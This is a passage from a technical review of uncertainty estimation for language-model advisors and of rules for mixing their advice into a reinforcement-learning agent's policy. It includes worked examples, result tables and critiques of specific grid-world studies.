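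The typical failure is overconfidence, which temperature scaling can reduce by dividing the logits by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 flattens the distribution, and the developer chooses T using examples with known answers. In Zhang and colleagues' test on hard science questions, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the final step's token probabilities from 0.424 to 0.139, but it did not help to tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.614 before and 0.610 after).

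Reasoning can also reverse the relationship between a model's answer probability and its correctness. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability went with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. A final answer that only repeats the conclusion of the reasoning will have a high probability whether or not it is correct, which would explain why the probability is uninformative but not why the relationship reverses. Whatever the cause, a developer who turns reasoning on or off has to test again whether answer probability indicates correctness.

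Entropy uses the whole distribution instead of its largest value:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where the sum runs over the actions. Its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. The maximum for five actions is ln 5, about 1.609, and dividing by it gives a scale from 0 to 1. Entropy can separate cases that look the same by maximum probability. If "forward" and "left" each have 50%, the scaled entropy is 0.43. If "forward" has 50% and the other four actions have 12.5% each, it is 0.86.

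Entropy also requires only one call, but it needs the probability of every action. If the interface doesn't give these, the agent can estimate them by repeated sampling. However, entropy can be high simply because two actions are both good, even when the advisor isn't in doubt. An agent that faces directly away from the key can turn around by going left twice or right twice, so a perfect advisor might well give each turn a probability of 50%. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison trained their advisor with an oracle that assumes a single best action in each state, and testing against such an oracle would count one of the two turns as a mistake.

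### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at every training step so that the network doesn't come to depend on a few of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same prompt several times, in effect using a slightly different network each time. The answers should vary more where the training data left the correct answer unclear.

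Shoaeinaeini and Harrison average the action probabilities over the passes and use the entropy of the average as the uncertainty of the advice. They switch off 10% of the units, the rate used in BERT's original training. The method requires access to the model's weights and one run of the network per pass.

It also allows a split of the uncertainty, which *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines as follows:

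- total uncertainty = the entropy of the averaged probabilities
- aleatoric part = the average of the entropies of the single passes
- epistemic part = total − aleatoric.

Suppose three passes give these probabilities for "forward" and "left", and zero for the other three actions:

| Pass | Forward | Left | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
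| Averaged probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. The aleatoric part is the average of the three single entropies, 0.565, and the remaining 0.128 is epistemic. If all three passes had given each action a probability of 0.5, the total would be the same but the epistemic part would be zero. An agent that uses only the total can't distinguish an advisor whose passes contradict each other from one that consistently rates the two actions as equal.

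If an advisor splits its probability evenly between two of five actions, the entropy of its advice is ln 2, or 0.43 after dividing by ln 5 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. The advisor looks fairly sure on this scale even though its advice amounts to a coin toss, because only distributions that spread over three or more actions can score higher. A rule that accepts any advice with a scaled entropy below 0.5 would accept it. The maximum probability, 0.5, shows the uncertainty more clearly here.

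The two parts don't fully measure what their names suggest. The same 2025 work confirms that the epistemic part grows with the dropout rate, so it depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) reports that three passes at a dropout rate of 0.1 gave a non-zero epistemic part for all 500 sequences tested on each of two older models, GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B. This rules out a constant estimate, but random switching nearly always produces some variation, so the test doesn't show whether the variation indicates errors.

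Direct tests are not encouraging. In *UAT-LITE* (2026), ten passes improved BERT's calibration, but temperature scaling, which needs only one pass, improved it much more. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, ran 19 small models 100 times each on true-or-false questions. Dropout lowered accuracy in ten of them, and one model fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing. However, they scored each pass separately. Averaging the probabilities across passes first, as Shoaeinaeini and Harrison do, might have reduced accuracy less.

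### Whether current models use dropout

The case for Monte Carlo dropout assumes that the network was trained with dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a dropout rate of 0.1, but that large modern models are generally trained without it. Dropout helps prevent a network from memorizing data it is trained on repeatedly, and these models train on most of their text only once. When Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on a single pass through the data, those without dropout performed better.

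Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) describe the same decline in *Don't Drop Dropout*. GPT-3 kept dropout, PaLM used it only in fine-tuning, and LLaMA-style models no longer have any documented dropout. The default configuration for Qwen3 in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* sets dropout on the attention probabilities to zero. Elhoushi and colleagues argue for bringing back a version of dropout that skips whole layers, which could make future models more tolerant of having parts switched off at random.

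Researchers can still apply dropout to a model trained without it, but this can make the model less accurate. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) found that randomly dropping only 1% of the outputs in some of a model's higher layers reduced its accuracy on commonsense questions from 70.1% to 67.5%. Adding a little random noise to the same kind of signal did not reduce accuracy (70.8%), so noise is probably the better choice for current open models. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which closed interfaces don't provide.

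### Ensembles and the cost of each method

An ensemble averages the action probabilities of several advisors. Its uncertainty splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts as before, with models in place of dropout passes. If the members are copies of one model trained from different starting points, the developer pays for every training run as well as every call. With ready-made models from different companies, the developer pays only for the calls, and closed interfaces are enough if the developer prompts each model for its confidence or samples several answers from it.

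| Estimator | Access needed | Cost per suggestion | Closed interface | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 1 call | Yes | High, round numbers that react too little to difficulty |
| Repeated sampling | Text | K calls | Yes | Full agreement on a wrong answer |
| Maximum token probability | Token probabilities | 1 call | Some | Overconfidence; can reverse when the model reasons |
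| Entropy of action probabilities | Probability of every action | 1 call | Some, or by repeated sampling | Counts two good actions as doubt |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Weights | 1 run per pass | No | Lower accuracy in models trained without dropout |
| Ensemble | Several models | 1 or more calls per member | Yes, with ready-made models | Members that share an error |

### Errors the advisor makes consistently

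Sampling, entropy, dropout and stated confidence all measure how strongly the advisor favors an answer, and none checks that answer against the grid. Suppose the advisor has confused left and right, and in some state gives "left" a probability of 99% when the correct action is "right". Nearly every sample will be "left", and the scaled entropy will be about 0.03. Dropout may not change the answer either, because a firmly learned mistake can persist when a tenth of the units are dropped. If the prompt asks for a confidence, the number comes from the same confused model.

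Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect on factual questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC of an entropy computed from samples was 0.88 when the wrong answers varied and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, since right answers can't vary less than errors that never vary, so the other results are more informative. The AUROC of token probability fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and that of a prompt asking the model to check its own answer from 0.76 to 0.63. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

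Reasoning also makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. In Althoubi's experiment with mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51% when reasoning was turned on in the 8-billion-parameter model. It rose in all ten comparisons across tests and model sizes. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so an advisor that reasons will probably give better advice but make errors that are harder to catch.

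A different model can catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This favors ensembles of different models over copies of one. The benefit may be smaller in a grid, where two models will more often pick the same wrong action by chance because there are only four. And if the program that describes the state reports a locked door as open, every model in the ensemble will receive the same false prompt.

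### Uncertainty in a model that learns from rewards

Rewards provide a check on uncertainty estimates from outside the model. In *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024) tested such estimates in a contextual bandit, a one-step version of reinforcement learning. The model reads a text, picks an action and gets a reward for that action only, and its choice doesn't affect the next text.

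The model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, had to decide whether to publish user comments. Withholding a comment always earned a reward of 0.5, while publishing earned 1 if the comment was harmless and −0.5 if it was toxic. Publishing is therefore worthwhile only if the comment has more than a two-thirds chance of being harmless. Felicioni and colleagues replaced GPT-2's last layer with one that predicts the reward of each action, and they retrained the model after every batch of 32 comments.

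A greedy model always takes the action with the higher predicted reward. If it starts out too pessimistic about publishing, it withholds comments, earns its steady 0.5 and gets no evidence that it was wrong. Thompson sampling avoids this by drawing one plausible version of the model for each decision and taking the action that this version rates highest. When the model is unsure, the versions differ, so it sometimes tries the other action. Felicioni and colleagues drew the versions in several ways:

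- Dropout: one pass with random units off, which adds no cost.
- Laplace approximation: random weights from a bell curve around the trained weights, narrow where the data determine a weight well and wide where they don't. One variant covers all the weights in simplified form, and another covers only the last layer but does so in full.
- Epinet: a small additional network that takes a random input and shifts the predictions accordingly.

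They measured regret, the reward lost relative to the best possible policy, over 100 batches and 20 runs on each of four text collections. Last-layer Laplace had the lowest regret on all four, and the epinet also beat the greedy model on all four. Dropout beat the greedy model on two collections and roughly tied with it on the other two. Last-layer Laplace also had the lowest regret in a further test on one collection with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

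Dropout thus required the least computation but was one of the weakest estimates, even in a model trained with it. Felicioni and colleagues used uncertainty to make a learning model explore, whereas an agent with a fixed advisor uses it to decide which suggestions to distrust. An estimate that works well for exploration won't necessarily help the agent identify bad advice.

### Recalibrating confidence against whole episodes

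Two methods from 2026 use the outcomes of multi-step tasks to correct a model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues record the log-probability of every token the model produces during a task and condense these into 48 features, such as how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, and how long the task takes. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum mapped to the range from 0 to 1, then predicts success from these features. It has so few parameters that a few hundred labeled runs are enough to train it.

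On the hard science questions, the version that keeps only the most useful features had an ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.454 for stated confidence, and it raised the AUROC from 0.593 to 0.706. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but the AUROC only rose from 0.614 to 0.644. Most of the drop in ECE must have come from learning that the model usually fails. The method needs token probabilities, and it gives its score at the end of a run, too late for the agent to weight the advice it received during the run.

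Hathidara's method uses reinforcement learning to train the model to state, at every step, the probability c that the whole episode will succeed. The reward for each statement is 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails. Because this reward is one minus the Brier score, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability.

On ALFWorld's text-based household tasks, four variants of this training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and its Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. However, only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful episodes, so a model that always gave 5.7% as the probability of success would have had an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the gain came from learning this base rate. The AUROC over the first three steps, which is better evidence of discrimination,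 rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, the model did not clearly get better at telling them apart. It had learned to recognize early which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts were going badly. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, it did get better at telling attempts apart in the first few steps.

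Such training would also be difficult for an agent with an advisor, because every step of a failed episode counts as a failure, even where the advice was good, and the outcome also depends on how well the agent acts when it doesn't follow the advice. As the agent improves, the same advice will lead to success more often, so a confidence that was calibrated at the start of training will gradually become too low.

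## Mixing advised actions with the agent's own policy

An agent that has a suggestion and an estimate of how uncertain that suggestion is still needs a rule for choosing its next action. The most direct rules combine the advisor's action probabilities with the agent's own and sample an action from the result. These rules originated in work with human trainers, which represented the trainer's reliability as a single number.

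### Policy shaping with human labels

In *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013), this number is the trainer's consistency, C, the probability that a "right" or "wrong" label agrees with the best policy. Let d be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for one action in one state. The probability that this action is optimal is

Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ).

Suppose C is 0.8 and the action has three "right" labels and one "wrong" label. Then d is 2, and the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. With a less consistent trainer (C = 0.55), the same labels give a probability of only 60%. If C is 0.5, the labels are random and the formula always returns 50%.

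The formula evaluates each action separately. If exactly one action is optimal, a "right" label for one action is also evidence against the others. In that case, each action has a weight of (C / (1 − C))ᵈ, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With C = 0.8, every net "right" label multiplies an action's weight by four. If "forward" has d = 2, "left" has d = −1 and the other three actions have no labels, the weights are 16, 0.25, 1, 1 and 1, and "forward" has a probability of 83%.

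The agent combines these probabilities with its own policy by multiplying the two for each action and rescaling the products so that they sum to 1:

P(a) ∝ P_labels(a) × P_agent(a).

An agent that gives "left" a probability of 60% and the other four actions 10% each would go forward with a probability of 78% after taking these labels into account. Multiplying the two sources' probabilities is correct if their errors are independent given the right answer.

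Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program instead of a human trainer so they could vary the label quality. They scored total reward over 300 episodes on a scale where 0 is the unaided agent's reward and 1 is the maximum. With a correct label after every action, the method scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.58 and 0.16 for the best of three alternatives. When they made the labels less consistent, the method matched the unaided agent, while all three alternatives did worse than the unaided agent in Pac-Man.

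The method needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can leave the agent with a worse policy, especially if labels are rare.

C is also a single value for the whole trainer. A language model may give good advice near the key and poor advice near the door, so an agent using one value would give the advice too little weight near the key and too much near the door.

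### Weighting each suggestion by its entropy

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison replace the fixed C with a weight that changes at every step. They scale the entropy of BERT's averaged dropout passes to a number H between 0 and 1, then use it to mix the averaged advice with the agent's policy:

P(a) = (1 − H) × P_advisor(a) + H × P_agent(a).

The agent draws its action from P.

The agent follows the advice when the advisor is certain (H = 0) and its own policy when the advisor rates all actions equally (H = 1).

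The scaling keeps both weights between 0 and 1. Without it, five equally likely actions would give the advisor a weight of 1 − 1.609 = −0.609. For an action to which the advisor gives a probability of 0.2 and the agent 0.05, the formula would return −0.609 × 0.2 + 1.609 × 0.05 = −0.04, which can't be a probability.

Bhatta and colleagues scale the entropy H as (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min). If H_min is 0 and H_max is ln 5, this equals dividing H by ln 5. If they are instead the lowest and highest entropies observed so far, the most certain suggestion always gets full weight, even if the advisor was never very certain.

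*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), a survey, would class this mixing as decision biasing, because the advice changes the action taken but not the agent's policy. The agent learns from the advice only indirectly, through the outcomes of following it.

### Two rules in the same state

Suppose the agent has to turn left, but the advisor wrongly gives "forward" 0.9 and "left" 0.1. The agent has already learned better and gives "forward" 0.05 and "left" 0.95. The entropy of the advice is 0.325 nats, so H is 0.325 / 1.609, or about 0.20. The weighted sum gives "forward" a probability of

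0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.73.

Multiplication gives 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for "forward" and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for "left", and after rescaling "forward" has 32%. The difference grows as the agent learns:

| Agent's own probability of "forward" | Weighted sum | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 90% |
| 5% | 73% | 32% |
| 1% | 72% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 72% | 1% |

With the weighted sum, the probability of "forward" can't fall below (1 − H) × 0.9, or about 72%, whatever the agent learns. The advisor's weights are fixed, so it makes the same mistake each time the agent returns to this state. If "forward" leads into a wall, the agent needs about 3.5 attempts on average before it turns, or about 22 if the advisor gives "forward" a probability of 0.99. If "forward" leads into a hole, the agent falls in at least 72% of the time, even after it has learned to avoid the hole.

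Most of the gap in the second row comes from the weights. Multiplication gives both policies full weight, while the weighted sum gives the agent's policy a weight of only 0.2. A weighted product, which raises the two probabilities to the powers 0.8 and 0.2 before multiplying them, would also choose "forward" about 76% of the time.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a source can veto an option by giving it zero probability when distributions are combined by a product, but not when they are combined by a weighted average. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has checked the first bed and the other has checked the second, so each gives the bed they checked almost no probability and splits the rest equally between the other two. Averaging gives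 the third bed a probability of 50%, while an equally weighted product gives it about 95%, which is much closer to what the two checks imply.

The veto can also harm the agent. If the advisor gives the correct action zero probability, multiplication blocks that action permanently, and a probability of one in a million nearly blocks it. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum probability for every action.

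Multiplication also overstates the evidence if the two sources rely on the same information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* compares experts who have seen the same coin toss with experts who have seen different ones. Their combined forecast should be more extreme than either forecast alone only if they saw different tosses. An agent that has followed an advisor for thousands of steps has probably absorbed some of the advisor's tendencies, and multiplying the two policies would then count those tendencies twice.

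Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, use a form of multiplication that doesn't require the advisor's probability for every action. They sample five suggestions from a language model, and the agent chooses among them according to its Q-values, its estimates of the future reward from each action. With more samples, the result approaches the advisor's probability multiplied by exp(Q/α), where α sets how strongly the Q-values count. With only five, an action can be missing from the suggestions. In the example above, all five would be "forward" 59% of the time, and the agent would then have no chance to turn left.

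### Withdrawing the advice

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the return of a mixed policy stays within a limited distance of the teacher's. Keeping the teacher in control therefore protects the agent while it is worse than the teacher, but can hold it back once it is better.

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The student tries to overtake, but its cautious teacher takes over whenever the two disagree, so the car never gets past. In the paper's alternative, the teacher takes over only if the expected long-run reward of its action exceeds that of the student's by at least a set margin. This requires an estimate of the teacher's future rewards, which action probabilities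 alone don't provide.

A simpler remedy is to reduce the advisor's weight to zero over time. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) shows that the agent will then still reach the optimal policy, provided the underlying algorithm would reach it without advice. The weight should fall quickly if the advice is bad and slowly if it is good, so a developer who doesn't know the quality of the advice has to guess the speed. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adapts the use of advice once per episode and suggests doing so for every state and action as future work. Entropy weighting already adjusts at every step, but the advisor's weight doesn't tend to fall as the agent improves.

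Some agents do keep performing after their advice ends. In an earlier study from Harrison's group, *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021), Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues trained an advisor on people's written explanations of moves in Frogger. They lowered the weight on its advice by 0.2 every 2,000 episodes until it reached zero after about 6,000. In a version of the game that rewarded only reaching the goal and penalized only dying, the unaided agent learned to stand still. The advised agent reached the goal and kept doing so after the advice stopped.

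*Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* stopped the advice after 64 episodes of a network-defense task. Agents that had drawn actions from the advisor's full distribution then earned a reward of about 68 per episode, while agents that had received only its top choice earned about 59. The unaided agent needed about 4,800 episodes to catch up.

### Learning from actions the agent did not choose

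PPO assumes that the agent's own recent policy produced the actions it learns from. Its updates depend on a ratio, which *COPC* (2026) writes in general form as

ρ = π(a | s) / μ(a | s),

where π is the policy in training and μ is the behavior policy, the one that actually chose the action. When an agent acts alone, μ is its own policy from before the update. When it draws actions from a mixture, μ is the mixture. Bhatta and colleagues' algorithm stores the state, action, reward and next state for PPO, but not the mixture's probability for the action.

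If PPO uses the agent's old policy in the denominator instead of the mixture, it weights the actions incorrectly. In the example state, the mixture chooses "forward" on about 73 of every 100 visits, while the agent alone would choose it on 5. The update therefore counts "forward" about 15 times too heavily and "left" less than a third as much as it should.

This doesn't necessarily push the agent towards "forward", because PPO still lowers the probability of actions that turn out worse than expected. But the expected reward comes from a critic, a network that predicts future reward and is trained on episodes in which the advisor helps. An action can therefore look good just because the advisor will handle the steps that follow it.

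Putting the mixture's probability in the denominator creates a different problem. The ratio starts at 0.05 / 0.73 = 0.07 for "forward" and 0.95 / 0.27 = 3.5 for "left", both outside PPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping therefore prevents the agent from learning when "left" turns out well or "forward" turns out badly, but not when the opposite happens by chance. The agent is then more likely to lose what it has learned than to strengthen it.

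A consistent alternative is to use the mixture in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, since the mixture is the policy that chooses the actions. The agent's probabilities then affect the ratio only through their weight H, which is small when the advisor is confident. The agent therefore learns slowly wherever the advisor is confident, even if the advice is wrong.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studies a related case, in which a separate controller takes over when a simulated walking robot is about to lose its balance. The paper proves that PPO's gradient is unbiased if the calculation skips the controller's steps but still counts the rewards from the whole episode. In the paper's tests, weighting the steps by probability ratios was far noisier, and a version that capped the ratios lost 40% of the reward on a four-legged robot.

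The same idea should work for the weighted sum. The advisor could take control at each step with probability 1 − H, and the agent could leave those steps out of the gradient. The agent would then learn from only 20% of its visits to the example state. The proof also concerns the return of the agent and the controller acting together. Daneshmand and colleagues plan to keep their controller after training, but a developer who wants to remove the advisor needs an agent that performs well alone.

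Reweighting single actions does not change which states the agent visits. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes this limit of its own correction, which adjusts for who wrote each word but not for the situations that the teacher's earlier steps led to. Xue and colleagues give a bound on the shift in visited states that shrinks as the teacher intervenes less, but with γ = 0.99 the bound is too loose to be informative unless interventions are very rare or the two policies are nearly identical.

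### The 2024 experiment

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison tested the weighted sum in MiniGrid's Unlock Pickup environment, adapted to the key-and-door task. The agent processes an image of the grid, and BERT receives the text prompt. One sample prompt places the agent at (4, 2) facing left, the key at (2, 1) and the door at (4, 3), gives "pick up key" as the current mission, and asks for the shortest route. The prompt lists "open door" as action 4, while the environment uses 5, so the program between them has to convert the number.

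They fine-tuned BERT on 15,000 states for the smaller grid and 21,500 for the larger one. They left dropout off during fine-tuning and turned it on only when BERT gave advice.

The rewards were less sparse than in the standard puzzle. The agent earned 0.5 for the key, 0.5 for the door and 0.2 for the goal, plus a bonus for finishing quickly, and lost 0.02 whenever it tried to pick up or open something in the wrong place. Each run lasted 3,040 episodes. The main result is the area under the curve of average reward, which, divided by the number of episodes, is roughly the mean reward per episode.

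| Run | Grid | Reward area | Area per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy weighting with dropout | 4×4 | 4,319 | 1.42 |
| Advice without dropout | 4×4 | 4,240 | 1.39 |
| Linear decay of the advisor's weight | 4×4 | 2,978 | 0.98 |
| No advice | 4×4 | 938 | 0.31 |
| Entropy weighting with dropout | 3×3 | 4,194 | 1.38 |

Advice clearly helped, making the area 4.6 times as large as without it. Dropout added less than 2%, and with a single random seed, we can't tell whether such a small difference would appear again in a second run. The drop in the smaller grid was larger, at about 3%. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison suggest that another cause, besides overconfidence, is the greater variety of states the agent can learn from in the larger grid.

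Entropy weighting beat linear decay by 45%, but the comparison favors entropy weighting because its agent had help throughout, while the advisor's weight in the linear run fell from 1 at the start to 0 in the last episode. Reward in the linear run fell as the advice faded, which suggests that the agent had learned little it could use without advice.

A rough calculation supports this. The best agent leveled off at a reward of about 1.6 and the unaided agent at about 0.4. If reward fell in a straight line from 1.6 to 0.4 over 3,040 episodes, the area under the line would be 3,040, close to the observed 2,978. Reward need not fall in proportion to the advisor's weight, but one would expect roughly this result if the advised agent's own policy ended up no better than the unaided agent's.

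Shoaeinaeini and Harrison also compared two confidence measures, the maximum probability and 1 minus the scaled entropy. Their discrimination score is the share of wrong suggestions with an uncertainty above 50%.

| Grid | Dropout | Confidence measure | ECE | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | Off | Entropy | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 4×4 | Off | Maximum probability | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
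| 4×4 | On | Entropy | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4×4 | On | Maximum probability | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 3×3 | On | Entropy | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 3×3 | On | Maximum probability | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.75 |

In the 4×4 grid, changing the uncertainty measure lowered the calibration error by 0.11, while dropout lowered it by only 0.01. The discrimination score is calculated only from incorrect suggestions, so a measure that marked every suggestion as uncertain would get a perfect score of 1.

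As with Bhatta and colleagues' advisor, overconfidence alone can't explain the larger calibration errors, because at 90% accuracy it can contribute at most 0.10 to an ECE of 0.26.

### The 2026 successor

Bhatta and colleagues kept the mixing rule but used A*, a shortest-path search algorithm, as the oracle for their 21,500 training examples. Both the advisor and the agent's network use BERT's representation of the prompt. The advisor made eight passes per action at a dropout rate of 0.1, and training lasted 1,000 episodes of at most 50 steps.

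| Method | Success, 4×4 | Steps, 4×4 | Reward area, 4×4 | Success, 8×8 | Steps, 8×8 | Reward area, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy weighting with dropout | 99.9% | 7.2 | 2,055 | 99.7% | 15.4 | 1,887 |
| Advice without dropout | 94.0% | 18.4 | 1,706 | 72.3% | 38.6 | 1,114 |
| "Linear RL (PPO)" | 74.9% | 15.8 | 1,866 | 0.1% | 50.0 | −290 |
| Q-learning | 82.4% | 16.2 | 1,516 | 41.4% | 40.8 | 627 |
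| Deep Q-network | 11.6% | 31.7 | 317 | 3.0% | 47.9 | 136 |
| PPO without advice | 5.9% | 35.5 | 221 | 0.0% | 50.0 | −358 |

Dropout appears to matter much more here than in the 2024 study. It raised the reward area by 20% in the smaller grid and 69% in the larger one. Bhatta and colleagues attribute the gain to better confidence estimates, but that doesn't explain why almost the same method gained less than 2% in 2024.

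They also describe the "Linear RL" run in two incompatible ways, once as PPO alone and once as a run in which the advisor starts with full control and the agent gradually takes over. In the larger grid, the run succeeded in one of 1,000 episodes. That doesn't fit the second description, because an advisor with 99.17% accuracy should have won many of the early episodes.

The main success rates were measured during training, with the advice on. The agent succeeded in 999 of 1,000 episodes in the smaller grid. PPO updated its policy only after every 50 episodes, so at least 49 of the first 50 must have succeeded before the agent had learned anything. A perfect seven-step run earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.86 = 2.06, and the average over all of training was 2.02. BERT was evidently solving the puzzle from the start. The comparison doesn't show what the agent learned, because it has no run in which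 BERT acts alone and no test of the agent without BERT.

Bhatta and colleagues then tried nine combinations of dropout rate (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2) and number of passes (4, 8 and 12) in the smaller grid. Eight of them gave nearly the same reward area, between 2,048 and 2,056. The ninth, a rate of 0.05 with four passes, gave an area of 599, and the agent took an average of 50 steps, the maximum.

There is no obvious reason for four passes at a rate of 0.05 to fail, since four passes worked at both higher rates and a rate of 0.05 worked with eight and twelve passes. More likely, runs occasionally fail for reasons unrelated to the setting. All the experiments used a single seed, 42, so the same kind of failure could have lowered the score of any baseline.

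The calibration results are mixed too:

| Advisor | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 4×4 | 90% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Bhatta and colleagues, without dropout | 99.17% | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Bhatta and colleagues, with dropout | 99.17% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The new advisor has a much better Brier score than its predecessor but a worse ECE. This would happen if the new advisor were nearly always right but underconfident. For example, an advisor that is right 99.17% of the time and always states 80% confidence has an ECE of 0.19 and a Brier score of 0.045, close to the reported values. The better Brier score therefore probably comes from higher accuracy, not better calibration.

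Bhatta and colleagues also report a discrimination score of 1.00, against 0.80 for the earlier study, but the two scores aren't comparable because the first is an AUROC and the second is the share of wrong suggestions marked as uncertain. The perfect score may also depend on only a few mistakes, since fewer than one suggestion in a hundred was wrong.

### If an oracle can train the advisor, why not use the oracle?

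Both studies depend on a program that gives the right move in every training state. A developer with such a program could use it to solve the puzzle, use it as a perfect advisor, or train the agent's network directly on the 21,500 examples. Any of these would be simpler than running BERT eight times per action, but neither study compares its method with them.

The BERT studies each tested one advisor per grid, so they don't show how well entropy weighting works as advice gets worse. This limits the grid's usefulness even as a test bed. Griffith and colleagues also used a program as the trainer, but they did so to control how often the labels were wrong, and they tested several levels of quality.

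Another defense of the advisor is that it may work where the oracle doesn't, but this applies only to tasks that the oracle can't solve, or solves too slowly to use at every step. Bhatta and colleagues trained BERT on an 8×4 grid, and it still gave good advice in the 8×8 grid, but the oracle, A*, would work there too without retraining.

The training data can come from people instead of an oracle. Tasrin and colleagues used 1,935 examples from online workers, who explained in ordinary language why a move made sense. This is a realistic source of data for tasks that people understand but nobody has programmed a solution to.

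Yan and colleagues used Qwen-1.5 models as advisors without any task-specific training. In household tasks from ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 19% of the time when it took the 7-billion-parameter model's first suggestion, and 62% when it used its learned Q-values to choose among five suggestions. On tasks the agent hadn't trained on, the success rate rose from 4% to 38%. With this method, the agent also learned to prepare a salad in a cooking game and to cross a frozen lake with holes in it, which the language model couldn't do alone.

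These results answer the objection for language-model advice in general, but not for entropy weighting. Yan and colleagues compute no separate uncertainty score. Their agent uses what it has learned from rewards to correct the advisor, and the weighted sum prevents this correction when the advisor is confident and wrong.

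## Training the agent to imitate advice and then outgrow it

When an advisor helps choose the action, as in the weighted sum, its confident mistakes continue no matter what the agent has learned. Another approach lets the agent choose every action itself and uses the advice in the agent's training loss, observations, or random exploratory actions.

### An imitation term in the loss

Zhou and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2024, called LLM4Teach. The agent first plays with its own policy. A program then describes each visited state to the language model and collects its advice, and the agent updates its network to reduce

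L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ × D(π_advisor, π_agent),

where θ stands for the network's parameters, L_RL is the ordinary PPO loss, and D is the divergence between the two policies, averaged over the visited states. The usual choice for D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π_advisor(a | s) × ln(π_advisor(a | s) / π_agent(a | s)),

which is zero when the two policies agree. The weight λ sets how strongly the agent imitates.

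The idea is older than language-model advisors. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added a similar term to the loss to help the student maximize its own rewards rather than converge to the teacher's policy. The student chose all the actions, so the mismatch that mixing causes in PPO didn't arise.

LLM4Teach changes λ in three stages, where i counts training iterations:

- λ = λ₀ − ki until iteration i₁
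- λ = λ_c, a small constant, from i₁ to i₂
- λ = 0 after i₂.

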